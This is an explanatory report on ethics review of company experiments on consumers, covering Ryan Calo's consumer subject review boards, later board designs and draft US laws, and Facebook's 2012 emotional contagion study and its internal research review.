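# Consumer subject review boards and ethics review of research inside companies

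## Research review boards and Ryan Calo's 2013 proposal for companies

In the United States, university researchers must usually get approval from an ethics committee before they experiment on people. Companies mostly need no outside approval to test changes on their customers, even if a test involves fifty million people. The best-known early proposal for narrowing this gap came from Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), he suggested that companies set up their own committees, called consumer subject review boards (CSRBs), to review research on consumers under set rules.

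Much of this research consists of A/B tests, in which a company shows randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Half the visitors to an online shop might see one layout of the payment page and half another. Because chance decides who sees which, a large enough difference in how much the two groups buy can be attributed to the layout. The same method works for prices, the number of advertisements in a video, or the wording of a message meant to stop someone cancelling a subscription. Users seldom know a test is under way.

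### What the academic rules require

*Where are human subjects in Big Data research?*, by Metcalf and Crawford, traces the academic review system to a series of abuses in American research, most notoriously the Tuskegee syphilis study, whose researchers kept effective treatment from poor black men so that they could go on observing the disease. In 1974 Congress set up a national commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. Its eleven members produced the Belmont Report of 1979, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*. The report names three principles and ties each to a practical requirement.

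Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those who are not. In practice it calls for informed consent, which means that people agree to take part in a study after learning what it involves and what the risks are. Beneficence means doing no harm, and making a study's benefits as large and its harms as small as possible, so someone has to weigh the benefits against the harms before the study begins. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. A researcher should not pick prisoners or welfare patients as subjects just because they are easy to reach.

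The exceptions to consent matter for A/B tests because telling people about a test could change how they behave. The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold some information if the study cannot work otherwise, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is a plan to inform people afterwards where appropriate. It also warns against confusing studies that disclosure would ruin with those in which disclosure "would simply inconvenience the investigator."

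The Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share, puts these principles into practice by requiring an institutional review board (IRB) to approve covered research before it starts. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board needs at least five members of varying backgrounds, including one scientist, one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may not help review it, except to supply information. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and it can halt a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. University officials may block research that the board has approved, but they can't authorize research without the board's approval. The board keeps minutes and records of votes, which federal officials can inspect.

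A board can also waive consent altogether, but only if the study carries no more than minimal risk, roughly that of daily life or a routine examination. The study must also be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare. So even under the full academic rules, many harmless A/B tests could probably go ahead without consent, though somebody would still have to decide that they were harmless.

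Most company research falls outside the system because the federal government doesn't fund it. The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Its definition of an institution includes private entities, so a company that took a federal grant to study people would be covered. The rule also counts manipulating a person's environment for research purposes as an "intervention," which can include experiments run by technology companies. Its definition of research is narrower, covering only systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge," and a company choosing between two payment pages could say that it only wants to learn about its own payment page.

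The rule also leaves out much research on data, whoever pays for it. Studies of existing information are exempt if the information is publicly available, or if the researcher records it without identifying anyone, contacts none of the people and does not try to re-identify them. Meyer, Basl and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the ethics of user-sourced online data collection and sharing*, point out that once a research repository holds data without direct identifiers, the rule does not cover later research using the data at all, because it no longer counts as research on human subjects.

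That assumption is shaky. Metcalf and Crawford describe how New York City's taxi commission released records of 173 million rides in 2013 with the drivers' medallion numbers disguised. Outsiders soon undid the disguise and could then calculate a driver's annual income and infer a home address. One researcher showed how to guess which drivers were devout Muslims by looking at who had stopped at prayer times. Companies hold far richer records, and much of their business involves combining them. Extending the Common Rule to companies unchanged would therefore leave out some of the research most likely to reveal private information about people.

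### Why Calo thought consumers needed protection

Calo wrote his essay for a 2013 symposium on privacy and big data, a year before the public outcry over Facebook's emotional contagion experiment. He begins with the reasons people study each other closely. A tennis player who films a rival's practice is looking for weaknesses, while a doctor who studies a patient is trying to help. Companies study consumers for both reasons, and Calo argues that they have two advantages when they are trying to win.

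Companies have two advantages over their customers, information and control of the setting. Shops and websites record what their customers do, buy further profiles from data brokers and search the results for patterns. The company also writes the contract and designs the page or store where the customer has to deal with it. Calo cites a study of Apple's progress bar, the strip that fills up during a download, in which a new design made the wait seem 11% shorter. That design is harmless, but companies can use the same control for other purposes.

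As an example of consumers losing, Calo cites some banks' use of software to order transactions so that they could collect more overdraft fees. Suppose a customer with $100 in an account makes payments of $10, $20, $30 and $90 in one day. If the bank processes them in that order, only the last overdraws the account, and the customer owes one fee. If the bank processes them from largest to smallest, the $90 payment clears but the other three each incur a fee. Several banks later paid millions of dollars to settle lawsuits over the practice.

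Calo's other main example is the retailer Target, which used purchase histories to work out which customers were pregnant and then added baby products to the ads it sent them. He also cites reports of food companies engineering snacks to produce cravings, and imagines a marketer who knows what time of day a particular dieter is least able to resist. But he writes that big data will probably improve as many lives as it makes worse, and that the techniques used to find a customer's vulnerabilities can also be used to detect a deadly drug interaction.

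The overdraft scheme was a billing practice and Target's was an analysis of records it already had, so neither of the real cases is an A/B test. The overdraft case also shows that existing law had some effect, since Calo's draft of July 2013 remarked that banks no longer did this, a line missing from the published essay. In both cases a company used knowledge of its customers for its own gain, and in the overdraft case plainly against them. That concern is broader than experimentation, which makes a review board's job harder to define.

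In *Digital Market Manipulation*, Calo (2014) considered several legal alternatives to review boards. Outright bans could block useful products along with harmful ones, and might conflict with constitutional protection for commercial speech. Strict limits on collecting data would also cut off the data that companies use to detect fraud and improve their services. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law against companies, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. But a pitch timed to someone's weak moment may contain no false statement and may be avoidable with effort, so it can fall outside both categories. Disclosure rules are weak because companies can comply with them and still make the notices useless. Calo therefore looked for ways to change companies' incentives, and suggested both review boards and a requirement that large platforms offer a paid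 version, at perhaps ten dollars a month, that freed users from the marketing system.

### The proposal

The plan in Calo's essay has two parts. First, the FTC, the Commerce Department or industry itself would commission an interdisciplinary report on the ethics of consumer research. Like the Belmont Report, on which it would be modelled, it would set out broad principles without addressing particular technologies. Interested parties would go through the report at an intensive conference on neutral ground, for which Calo suggests his own university. The principles would then appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, or some equivalent.

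Each company that studies consumers on a large scale would also create a small internal committee of employees trained in different fields, such as law and engineering. The committee would follow rules set in advance. It could quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit consumers, but it would flag others for further review. Calo's example is an imagined study of how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before they demand their money back.

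The example shows how different the committee's job would be from an IRB's. Sitting through a few extra commercials carries very little risk, so an academic board would probably approve the study. The troubling part is that the cinema would use the result to show every audience as many commercials as it will tolerate. Under the Common Rule, IRBs should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among a study's risks, but Calo's committee would have to consider something very similar.

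Calo argues that the arrangement would benefit companies as well as consumers. A committee could spot a public relations disaster before it happened, such as the newspaper article about Target headed *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*. It could also make regulation more predictable, and might become the basis for an FTC safe harbor, a promise that companies following an approved procedure will not face enforcement over the conduct it covers. He ranks legitimacy as the greatest benefit, writing that consumers who pay attention ought to feel like guinea pigs, and that real guinea pigs at least have ethical guidelines.

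Calo did not want companies to copy the university system. Companies have to work quickly and at scale, keep trade secrets and satisfy investors. Their motives, cultures and responsibilities differ from each other's, and even more from those of universities. He also mentions the long-standing complaint that IRBs are slow and make skewed judgments. As an example of that complaint, Metcalf and Crawford describe a study in which intensive care doctors followed a simple checklist of accepted precautions when inserting catheters. The study saved 1,500 lives in 18 months. The researchers then faced penalties for not getting informed consent from every patient and practitioner, though no one would have needed that consent to keep treating patients without the checklist.

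Metcalf and Crawford summarise a general argument that the legal scholar and bioethicist Michelle Meyer draws from such cases. People question the ethics of the new version in a test but forget to question the old one, which may be worse and which everyone was already getting. Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion". If a company needs permission to test a change on some users but none to impose it on all of them, it has a reason to stop testing. This objection applies less to Calo's plan than to an IRB, since he speaks of reviewing initiatives that involve consumer data, which could include untested changes. But that is a very wide remit, because it covers nearly everything at a company that adjusts its product every day based on what users did the day before.

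### What the essay leaves open

Calo called the idea a thought experiment and conceded that companies would find plenty of ways to game it. He did not say who would choose the committee's members or whom they would answer to. A committee of company employees could still work, since universities also run their own boards, and Metcalf and Crawford describe the whole academic arrangement as a form of self-regulation. But an academic board includes an outside member, follows a rule on conflicts of interest and keeps records that a federal agency can read. Calo's committee would have none of these safeguards unless its "predetermined rules" required them, and he did not say who would write those rules.

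Calo also doesn't say whether the committee could stop a project. The moviegoer study is flagged for further review, but the essay doesn't say what happens after that. If the reviewers can only advise, an executive who wants the study can go ahead despite their objections.

Another doubt concerns cases in which the company profits because the customer loses. Calo answers doubts of this kind by arguing that the review process itself does good, and he cites other scholars of privacy law in support. Peter Swire found that a much-criticised disclosure law improved financial privacy by forcing firms to take stock of what they did with data. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger credited the rise of privacy professionals inside companies with better practice than the statutes alone would suggest. The argument is persuasive for harm that comes from carelessness, because an engineer who has to explain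 a test to a lawyer may notice a problem that nobody had considered. It is much less persuasive for the overdraft scheme, where the extra fees were the purpose and a committee of bank employees would have learned nothing from the review that the bank did not already know.

The benefits Calo promises companies are similarly limited, because fear of scandal protects customers only from practices they are likely to discover, and the manipulation that worries him most is the kind they would never notice. His 2014 article presents the committees as a way to align the interests of companies and consumers, but attaches no reward or penalty to their decisions. The safe harbor in his 2013 essay comes closest to doing so, because the FTC would have to judge whether a committee was, in Calo's words, "sufficiently robust and transparent" to deserve it. A company would then have to show an outsider how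 it reviews its research, which is hard to reconcile with protecting trade secrets, a reason Calo gives for keeping review internal. Jules Polonetsky, Omer Tene and Joseph Jerome addressed the choice between internal and external boards in a fuller design published two years after the essay.

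## The 2015 design for company review boards and two draft laws

Polonetsky, Tene and Jerome (2015), in *Beyond the Common Rule*, kept Calo's name for the boards and his view that companies should not simply copy universities. They added much of what his essay lacked, including a list of projects that a company should bring to its board, suggested members, and a legal benefit for companies that use one. All three worked at the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank whose supporters include business leaders. Calo worried mainly about companies studying customers to take advantage of them, while Polonetsky and colleagues were looking more for a responsible way to let companies use data when asking everyone's permission is impractical.

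### What a board would review

A board cannot review every business decision, so Polonetsky and colleagues name three kinds of project that should go to it. One is experiments on users. Without some review, they argue, academics could "launder" a study through a company to escape their university's IRB. They don't think such research is bad in itself. When Facebook worked with Johns Hopkins researchers to let people announce on their profiles that they were organ donors, more than 13,000 people signed up as donors in one day, over 21 times the usual number. But a company could use similar social pressure for worse purposes, and some uses should be off limits.

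Boards would also review non-contextual data use, meaning uses of personal data that people would not expect given the setting in which they shared it. In 2012 an app called Girls Around Me took locations that women had posted publicly on social networks and mapped them for users nearby. The app broke no privacy settings, but public outcry led the networks to cut off its access. Unexpected uses can also save lives. Medical researchers used search engine logs, with identities removed, to check whether people who had looked up both the antidepressant Paxil and the cholesterol drug Pravachol were more likely to search for symptoms of diabetes. The two drugs together turned out to raise blood sugar to diabetic levels, and about a million Americans were taking both.

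The last trigger is disparate impact, which means a project affects some groups worse than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Boston released an app that used the motion sensors in drivers' phones to report potholes. It found more potholes in wealthy areas than in poor ones, because more people there had smartphones and used the app. If the city had followed the data, it would have shifted repairs from poor neighbourhoods to rich ones. An IRB would probably have had nothing to review, since the app was a city service and not a study of the drivers.

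Most of Calo's examples would fall under one of these headings. His moviegoer study is an experiment, and Target's pregnancy predictions are a non-contextual use. Even the overdraft scheme might qualify, because the extra fees would fall mostly on people with little money. Polonetsky and colleagues don't say which experiments are too trivial to review, which is hard to decide at a company that runs A/B tests all day. Tene and Polonetsky were still asking when an A/B test becomes research on human subjects in *Beyond IRBs*, a follow-up paper written late in 2015.

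### The principles and the benefit-risk method

The board would apply the Belmont Report's three principles and a fourth, respect for law and the public interest. The fourth comes from the Menlo Report, the Department of Homeland Security's 2012 guide to the ethics of computer and network research. Under this principle, researchers should check that their work is legal, be open about their methods and results, and be accountable. Justice would require a board to check whether a project targets or harms vulnerable groups, such as children or people who are ill. Respect for persons corresponds to the familiar practice of giving users notice and a choice.

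The company boards would mostly handle projects in which users get neither notice nor choice. A board could ask whether the company could tell users afterwards or delete the data sooner, but it would decide mostly on beneficence, the weighing of benefits against harms. This test is looser than the one for academic research, because Polonetsky and colleagues do not limit research without consent to minimal risk. A large enough benefit could therefore justify a substantial risk.

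They had described how to weigh a project's benefits against its privacy risks in a 2014 white paper, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Comments, NIST Privacy Engineering Workshop* (2014) reprints. Many companies already used a standard procedure for listing privacy risks but had none for benefits. Under the proposed method, a company gives the benefit a raw value based on its type, recipients and size, then discounts that value by the probability of achieving the benefit. It compares the result with the privacy risk that remains after mitigation, such as removing names or letting people opt out. A project with a high benefit and a low risk goes ahead, one with a low benefit and a high risk stops, and the rest are marked "maybe".

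The white paper gives the example of an imaginary fitness app that records diet, exercise and sleep. Users are very likely to learn something about their health, but research on the data is much less certain to benefit society. In the example, the company's chief executive argues for keeping the data because it might one day raise life expectancy by up to 40 years. Discounting benefits by their probability prevents a large but unlikely benefit like this from justifying almost anything.

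The white paper has no numerical scale, so this example uses invented numbers to show how the arithmetic could work. Suppose a music app wants to test whether sad songs keep people listening. It would play more of them to a random group of users and compare that group's listening time with other users'. The board values the benefit at 60, with a probability of 0.5. It puts the risk at 40, mainly because some listeners may already be depressed, and subtracts 15 because the company agrees to keep the test short and exclude minors.

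Discounted benefit: 60 × 0.5 = 30

Remaining risk: 40 − 15 = 25

The test goes ahead. If the probability is 0.3, though, the benefit is 18 and the test does not go ahead. The cutoff is 25/60, or about 0.42, and nobody can estimate the chance of success that precisely before running the test. The estimate would probably come from the team that wants to run the test, at a company that earns more when people listen longer.

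Other numbers are just as uncertain. The white paper lists the company among the possible beneficiaries, so part of the 60 could be its own advertising revenue. Mitigation can also reduce the benefit. If a shorter test is worth only 50, the discounted benefit at a probability of 0.5 is 25, equal to the risk. Polonetsky and colleagues admit that the method lacks "mathematical accuracy", and they recommend repeating the calculation with different assumptions. That would at least show the board that this case could go either way. The board's independence is important because it would still have to decide whom to believe.

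### Internal and external boards

Polonetsky and colleagues recommend that any law allow both internal and external boards but give companies more legal protection for using an external one. An external board would be independent, serve several companies, follow principles that the FTC helped to write, and report to regulators. If someone challenged a project as unfair, the external board's approval would give the company a presumption of legitimacy, which the challenger would probably have to overcome. An internal board's approval would create no presumption, though the company could offer it as evidence in its defence.

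They still expect large companies to prefer internal boards. Outsiders would see one project at a time, know little about the rest of the business and have trouble following a project after approving it. A few external boards could also get more requests than they could handle, and companies would hesitate to show them trade secrets. The authors compare this with the old debate over company directors. Outside directors are more independent than executives but know less about the company, and they may not be very independent either, since management nominates and pays them. An external review board funded by fees from the companies it reviewed would face the same pressure.

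The company's privacy officer would chair an internal board that also included a lawyer, an ethics expert, and people from product, engineering, marketing and public relations. Tenured professors give university boards some of their independence. As a partial substitute, a company could promise to dismiss its privacy officer only for cause, and securities regulators could make listed companies disclose the reasons for any dismissal. The board would have its own budget to investigate projects, follow them after approval and hire outside experts.

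The board could also approve a project conditionally. Disparate impact may show up only after a system has been running for a while, so the board could let the project begin, watch its effects on different groups and then require changes. The board would document its membership, procedures and reasons so that regulators could examine a decision later. The public would see at least the general procedures.

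These safeguards are better than anything in Calo's essay, but they leave a lot to the company's discretion. Unlike an IRB, the board would not exclude people with a conflicting interest, since staff from product and marketing would be regular members, and outside members would be optional. Polonetsky and colleagues write that the board's composition "would have to be regulated", but later that the law should not dictate its makeup. As a compromise, they suggest that the FTC could give a decision less credence if the board had few independent members. In their follow-up paper, Tene and Polonetsky conceded that companies would find it hard to reproduce an IRB's final, unappealable decisions. They also cited Curtis Naser's warning that a body with less power than an IRB is merely advisory.

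### The White House draft of 2015

A few months before the article appeared, the Obama administration published a draft privacy law that included a similar board. The White House's *Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act* (2015) would have let companies use personal data fairly freely in ways that were "reasonable in light of context". For other uses, a company would have had to analyse the privacy risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them, including giving people prominent notice and a way to limit their exposure.

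Section 103(c) offered a way around the extra notice and control. A company could skip them if a Privacy Review Board, approved by the FTC, supervised the analysis and made four findings:

- Giving the extra notice and control was impractical.
- The analysis was likely to bring substantial benefits, and not only to the company.
- The company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the privacy risks, including those that came from not telling people.
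- The likely benefits outweighed the likely privacy risks.

The draft left open whether boards should be internal or external. It would have required the FTC to write minimum requirements within 180 days and to consider whether the two kinds needed different rules. The FTC would then have had 90 days to decide on each board's application, and could later have revoked that board's approval.

The music app might not have needed a board. The draft's definition of context covered data that a company would foreseeably use to improve or market a service the person had asked for. The company could have argued that choosing songs from people's listening records was such a use. If regulators disagreed, it could still have avoided the board by giving its users notice and a choice.

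A company that did go to a board would have trouble with at least two of the findings. An app can easily show its users a message, so the company would have to argue that notice was impractical because it would spoil the test. It would also have to show that someone other than the company would benefit. If longer listening helped only the company, the test would fail, however high its score. The draft counted emotional distress as a privacy risk, so the board could consider the effect on depressed listeners.

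### The DETOUR Act

The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (DETOUR Act, S. 2708), which two Democrats and two Republicans introduced in 2023, would require a company to get both a board's approval and the express consent of every user in the study, whereas the White House draft would have let a board's approval replace notice to users. Under the bill, a clause in the terms of service would not count as consent, and nobody under 17 could give it.

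The bill applied only to online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in a 30-day period. At least every 90 days, a company would have to tell the people in its studies the general purpose of the research. It would also have to tell the public about any covered research meant to increase engagement or turn users into customers. Its review board could approve a study, require changes or reject it. The company would set up the board, but would have to give the FTC the members' names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest. The FTC would write rules to protect the board from the company's influence.

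The 2023 bill covered only research with interventions designed to alter or manipulate users' emotions. Suppose the music app has 150 million users and plays them sad songs to find out whether sadness keeps them listening. The bill would probably cover this. But the company could call the same playlist a test of slow songs and argue that it was designed to change listening time, not mood.

That argument would not have worked under the Senate's 2021 version of the act (S. 3330), which covered the study of people's behaviour in general. This broader definition would have required informed consent even for an ordinary comparison of two payment pages. The narrower definition exempts harmless tests like that, but it also exempts tests closer to what worried Calo, such as tests of prices or of page designs that make a subscription harder to cancel, unless they are meant to affect people's emotions.

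Meyer's objection about the A/B illusion applies to both versions. If too few users agreed to take part, the company could drop the experiment and give everybody the sadder playlist, and the rules on research would not stop it.

Neither version became law. The *DETOUR Act* page in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the 2023 bill as defunct, and the sponsors do not appear to have reintroduced it in 2025 or 2026. Minnesota did enact a disclosure rule in its *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024). Under the rule, as published in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025), social media platforms must describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including the experimental conditions and certain results. The rule does not itself require consent or review. The trade association NetChoice sued to block the disclosure duties as the law took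 effect in July 2025, arguing that they compel speech in violation of the First Amendment, according to MLex's *NetChoice sues Minnesota over social media disclosure law* (2025).

### Objections from industry and consumer advocates

Industry groups complained that the White House draft would burden technology companies with excessive bureaucracy. Project DISCO made a similar complaint about the Minnesota proposal in *Minnesota Bills Miss the Mark and Could Leave Users in Dark*, predicting that confusing rules would hold back innovation. Polonetsky and colleagues reply that strict notice and consent rules would block more useful work than a review board would. They note that even FTC staff accepted that such rules could prevent beneficial new uses of data. Small companies could share an external board, and large ones could keep review in-house, where it would be faster.

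This is a fair answer for an unusual project such as the drug study, whose researchers could hardly have asked every search engine user for permission. It is weaker for routine experiments, because the burden of review depends on how many of them need it, and the 2015 design does not specify that.

Consumer groups, by contrast, objected that the White House draft let self-regulatory boards excuse uses of data that the draft itself treated as unreasonable. They also doubted that the FTC had the resources to vet what could be hundreds of boards and codes of conduct. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel (2017), in a paper also called *Beyond IRBs*, made a broader case against voluntary review, arguing that self-regulation rarely protects the weaker party when one side has much more power. Researchers largely regulated themselves in the 1950s and 1960s, and their failure to do it well led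 to the Belmont Report and the Common Rule.

Polonetsky and colleagues anticipated the charge that review boards are a ploy to prevent legislation. They answered that a well-designed board would make a company explain its decisions and leave a record for investigators, and would not shield it from regulators. They also admitted that without independent experts and openness, boards could simply approve what management wants.

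Garfinkel's history is a stronger argument against voluntary boards than against internal ones. University boards are also internal, but they must follow federal rules. A record inside a company protects people only if someone has a reason to ask for it, and the music app's listeners had little chance to complain about a test they had never heard of. The DETOUR Act's regular disclosures would have helped users learn about such tests, while the 2015 design requires nothing similar for individual experiments. Critics were already asking for more openness from Facebook, which had set up an internal review panel in October 2014.

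## Facebook's research review, from the 2014 outcry to the 2025 testimony

Facebook set up its review panel in response to a single experiment. For one week in January 2012, the company changed the selection of friends' posts shown to 689,003 people to test whether the emotions in those posts would spread. The public learned of it more than two years later, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock were at Cornell University at the time of the experiment.

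### The emotional contagion experiment

People's friends on Facebook post more than anyone can read, so an algorithm picks what appears in the News Feed, the main list of posts. For the experiment, software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained one from a negative list. Each time some users opened the feed, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. Other users lost negative posts in the same way. The omitted posts stayed on the friends' own pages, and private messages arrived as usual.

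Each of these two groups had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. About 47% of posts contained positive words and 22% contained negative ones, so removing a tenth of the positive posts cut about twice as much of the feed as removing a tenth of the negative posts. With a single control group, the researchers could have confused the effect of losing posts with the effect of losing positive ones. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once that week.

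The effects were tiny. For every 10,000 words they wrote, people who saw fewer positive posts used about 10 fewer positive words and 4 more negative ones than their control group. People who saw fewer negative posts used about 7 fewer negative words and 6 more positive ones. The average participant wrote only about 200 words that week, so the typical change was a fraction of one word. These effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, a bigger change that matters to a company that depends on people posting.

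Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects still matter on a network of Facebook's size, where even the smallest would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But Michelle Meyer, who described the A/B illusion, pointed out in *How an IRB Could Have Legitimately Approved the Facebook Experiment* that they measured users' words rather than their feelings. Someone whose friends sound less cheerful may simply feel freer to complain. Meyer also rejected the charge that Facebook had set out to make people sad. Earlier studies had suggested that friends' happy posts made people envious, so showing fewer of them might have made users feel better.

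### Why no IRB reviewed it beforehand

The experiment appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which requires its authors to follow the Common Rule. After the outcry, editor-in-chief Inder Verma explained the decision to publish in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. The Common Rule did not bind Facebook, and Cornell's IRB had decided that the project fell outside the university's programme for protecting research subjects because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. The paper had treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy when they joined as informed consent. Verma did not retract the paper, but was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been "fully consistent" with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

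Cornell made this decision although it had promised the government that its IRB would review all its research on people, whoever paid for it. Meyer explains that the promise applies only when a university is "engaged" in the research. Under federal guidance, a university is generally engaged when its staff obtain data about people by intervening in their lives, obtain identifiable private information about them, or obtain their consent. The two Cornell researchers had helped design the experiment and write the paper, while Kramer ran the experiment and analysed the data.

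Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper for the journal, gave Retraction Watch a different reason: the data had presumably existed already when the researchers applied to Cornell's IRB. Meyer calls this explanation disingenuous, because the Cornell researchers had helped design the experiment that produced the data, but still thinks the rules required no review. Polonetsky and colleagues later warned about academics laundering studies through companies. This case shows how easily that could happen, though nobody has shown that these researchers were trying to avoid review.

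Meyer also argues that an IRB could have approved the experiment. Its risk could count as minimal, because Facebook users already faced constant changes to their feeds in their daily lives, as well as deliberate attempts to upset them, such as charity appeals that show suffering animals. Full disclosure would have spoiled the experiment, because people who knew its purpose might have written differently.

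Meyer thought a complete waiver would have gone too far. Facebook could have told users something about this particular study and let them decline without ruining it, and the researchers should have told participants about it afterwards. So an IRB could have approved the experiment only with these changes.

The argument about risk is convincing for most users but perhaps not for all. Kramer and colleagues mention only one condition for inclusion, that people viewed Facebook in English, so the sample may have included teenagers and people with depression. An IRB could have asked Facebook to exclude minors, or to hide fewer than 90% of anyone's positive posts. Meyer's claim that altering consent would not harm users' rights is weaker. It relies on Facebook's data policy, which Meyer says in the same post is not directly relevant to an IRB, and Meyer quotes the 2014 version of the policy, although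 the experiment took place in 2012.

Measuring risk against daily life also means that the more companies manipulate people, the more manipulation researchers can call normal. Meyer thinks this objection has some merit but replies, much as with the A/B illusion, that Facebook needed nobody's permission to make the same change without studying it. If academics face much stricter rules than companies, the public will learn less about what companies do. That is a good reason not to penalise publication, but it doesn't justify exempting unpublished changes from all review.

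The technology researcher danah boyd thought the debate about IRBs and consent missed what had upset people. In *Untangling research and practice*, boyd attributed the anger to growing discomfort with big data and called for an approach to ethics that does not separate a company's research from its other practices.

### The 2014 framework and the 2016 process

Facebook announced its new rules in October 2014. In *Research at Facebook*, Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, conceded that the company should have considered ways to study the question without an experiment, had a wider and more senior group review the work, and explained it better. He did not mention consent or a chance to opt out, the two things that had concerned Verma.

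The rules applied to internal work as well as research that Facebook might publish. A project needed enhanced review before it began if it focused on a particular group, such as people of a certain age, or on deeply personal content "such as emotions". Work with academics also needed further review. A panel of senior researchers and staff from engineering, research, legal, privacy and policy teams carried out the reviews.

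Meyer (2014), in *Facebook Announces New Research Policies*, welcomed the promise to keep publishing but said that nobody could judge the panel without knowing who sat on it, how it worked and when it would waive consent. Meyer also asked whether its members had any training in research ethics and whether researchers could appeal an arbitrary rejection. Meyer was most alarmed by the suggestion that Facebook should have avoided an experiment, because experiments are the best way to find out what causes what and are not always riskier than observation. Meyer wanted reviewers to look at how much risk a study adds, whatever its method, and found it unclear why working with an academic should make a study need more review.

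In June 2016, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva of Facebook described the company's research review process in a law review article, *Evolving the IRB*. The Future of Privacy Forum announced the article in *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*. Jackman (2016) also set out the steps in a company post, *Research review at Facebook*.

All new employees learned the company's policies on privacy and data access, and anyone who did research also took a course on the review process. Before starting a study, an employee had to propose it to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve routine product tests, such as changing a button's colour. Studies of particular groups or deeply personal topics went to five reviewers with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. Leads could also send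 the reviewers any other proposal, and Jackman writes that leads tended to do so when in doubt.

The five reviewers looked at a study's possible benefits, including improvements to Facebook and contributions to general knowledge. They also looked for risks, such as harm to vulnerable people or privacy problems that the company's separate privacy review had not covered. They often consulted other experts, some from outside the company. The study could begin only when the whole group agreed that the benefits were clear and that the researchers had dealt with the possible harms.

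This last condition is stricter than the Common Rule, under which a majority of the board members at a meeting can approve a study. But Jackman does not say whether an executive could overrule the group or what happened when its members disagreed. Benefits to Facebook also counted, but Jackman does not say how much weight they got.

### The 2012 experiment under the new process

Under these rules, Kramer would have had to take the experiment to a research lead. It studied emotion, which Schroepfer had named as a reason for enhanced review. Jackman's shorter description does not mention emotions, but people's moods are surely a deeply personal topic, so the lead should have sent the proposal to the five reviewers.

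The reviewers would have had good reason to approve the experiment. If happy posts were making people miserable, Facebook and the public needed to know. But the experiment would show gloomier feeds to about 155,000 people, some of whom might already be depressed. The reviewers could have consulted a psychologist, excluded teenagers or shortened the test. They might also have followed Schroepfer's suggestion and asked for a study without an experiment. But Kramer and colleagues ran theirs partly because critics had questioned whether earlier observational studies could show that moods spread.

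Facebook has not published anything that shows which of these the reviewers would have chosen, or whether they would have required consent. Neither Schroepfer nor Jackman says when researchers had to ask users for permission. MIT Technology Review reported in 2016 that users consented to research by signing up for the service, the same kind of consent the 2014 paper had relied on. The reviewers could therefore have followed the process and still let the experiment run without telling users.

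The lead might also not have recognised that the study was about emotion. Kramer and colleagues describe it as a test of whether posts with emotional content are more engaging, one of many tests that Facebook ran on its ranking algorithm. An engineer could have proposed the same change to test how much people post, without measuring mood. The proposal would have looked like a routine product improvement, although users would have seen the same feeds.

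### Arguments about the board

That gives the research leads a lot of power. The Benton Institute's *Facebook Offers Details on How It Handles Research* (2016) notes that they decided at their own discretion which studies got a full review. Jackman answers that they were experts with ethics training who would rather refer too many studies than too few. She gives no figures, though, so outsiders can't tell what share of proposals the leads referred.

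Another criticism is that the reviewers all worked for Facebook. According to MIT Technology Review, Rey Junco, a professor at Iowa State University, said at a meeting that Jackman also attended, "You need someone on that review board who can't get fired." Junco also wanted the company to put more emphasis on consent. Facebook declined to name the five reviewers, according to the Benton Institute, and does not appear to have published any of their decisions. Outside critics therefore could not check whether the reviewers had ever refused a study the company wanted.

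Jackman and Kanerva argue that existing research ethics rules do not always address the problems companies face, and that no single model suits every company. Jackman also told the meeting that much of Facebook's research was the kind that academic boards generally exempt. These are reasonable grounds for quickly approving tests of things like button colours, and people who know the product may well notice risks that outsiders would miss. But they do not explain why the company had to keep the reviewers' names secret. Facebook could also have published summaries of its hardest cases without revealing much about its products, and other companies would have learned more from those than from a list of steps.

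### Lawyers and research at Meta

Facebook changed its name to Meta in 2021. That year a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal documents about harm to its users, including some of the company's own research. Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta for more than six years and studied its virtual reality products, told the Senate in 2025 that the company's lawyers tightened their control over research after Haugen's disclosures. He was one of six current and former employees who gave Congress sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents.

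Sattizahn writes in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that lawyers reviewed research on topics Meta considered sensitive, such as harm to children, at every stage. He says they told him that he could not do some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. They made him change other studies to collect less incriminating information, and told him how to analyse data, how to word reports and who could see them. He says they edited the results of nearly every report he published inside the company after Haugen's disclosures.

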